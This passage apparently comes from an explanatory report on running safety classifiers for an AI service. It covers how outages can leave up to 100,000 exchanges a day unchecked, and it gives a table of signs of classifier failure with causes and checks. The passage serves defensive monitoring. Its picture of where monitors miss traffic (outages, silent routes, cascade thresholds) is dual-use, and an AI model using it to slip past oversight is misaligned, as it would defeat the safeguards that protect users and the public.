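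Classifier outages can also leave exchanges unchecked. OpenAI reported reliability above 99.9% for both parts of its 2025 monitor. If that means each part successfully processes that share of exchanges, the hypothetical service could still have up to 100,000 unchecked exchanges a day. The company has to decide in advance whether to hold those replies until the classifier recovers or send them to users. Holding them is safer for biology and cybersecurity, but an outage would then interrupt many harmless conversations.

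A drop in the number of flags is the most misleading sign of failure, because it looks the same as a drop in false positives. The table lists some signs that a company can watch for without knowing its classifier's recall on real attackers.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A route suddenly produces no flags | The classifier or its logging is off | Send known test requests through that route |
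| Flags fall sharply after an update | Fewer mistakes, or lower recall | Run both versions on the same dangerous and harmless requests |
| Flags rise on one subject | News, a new product or an attack | Compare the rise with traffic on that subject and read a sample |
| The first stage of a cascade passes on much less traffic | Its threshold or input has changed | Have the second stage check a sample of what the first let through |
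| The model refuses less with classifiers off | An update has weakened its safety training | Repair that layer before launch, even if the whole system passes |
| Investigators find dangerous accounts with no flags | The classifier is missing a kind of request | Review the accounts' full histories and revise the definition or training data |
| Reviewers fall behind | Too many false flags, or a real increase in misuse | Sample the backlog and review the highest-risk accounts first |
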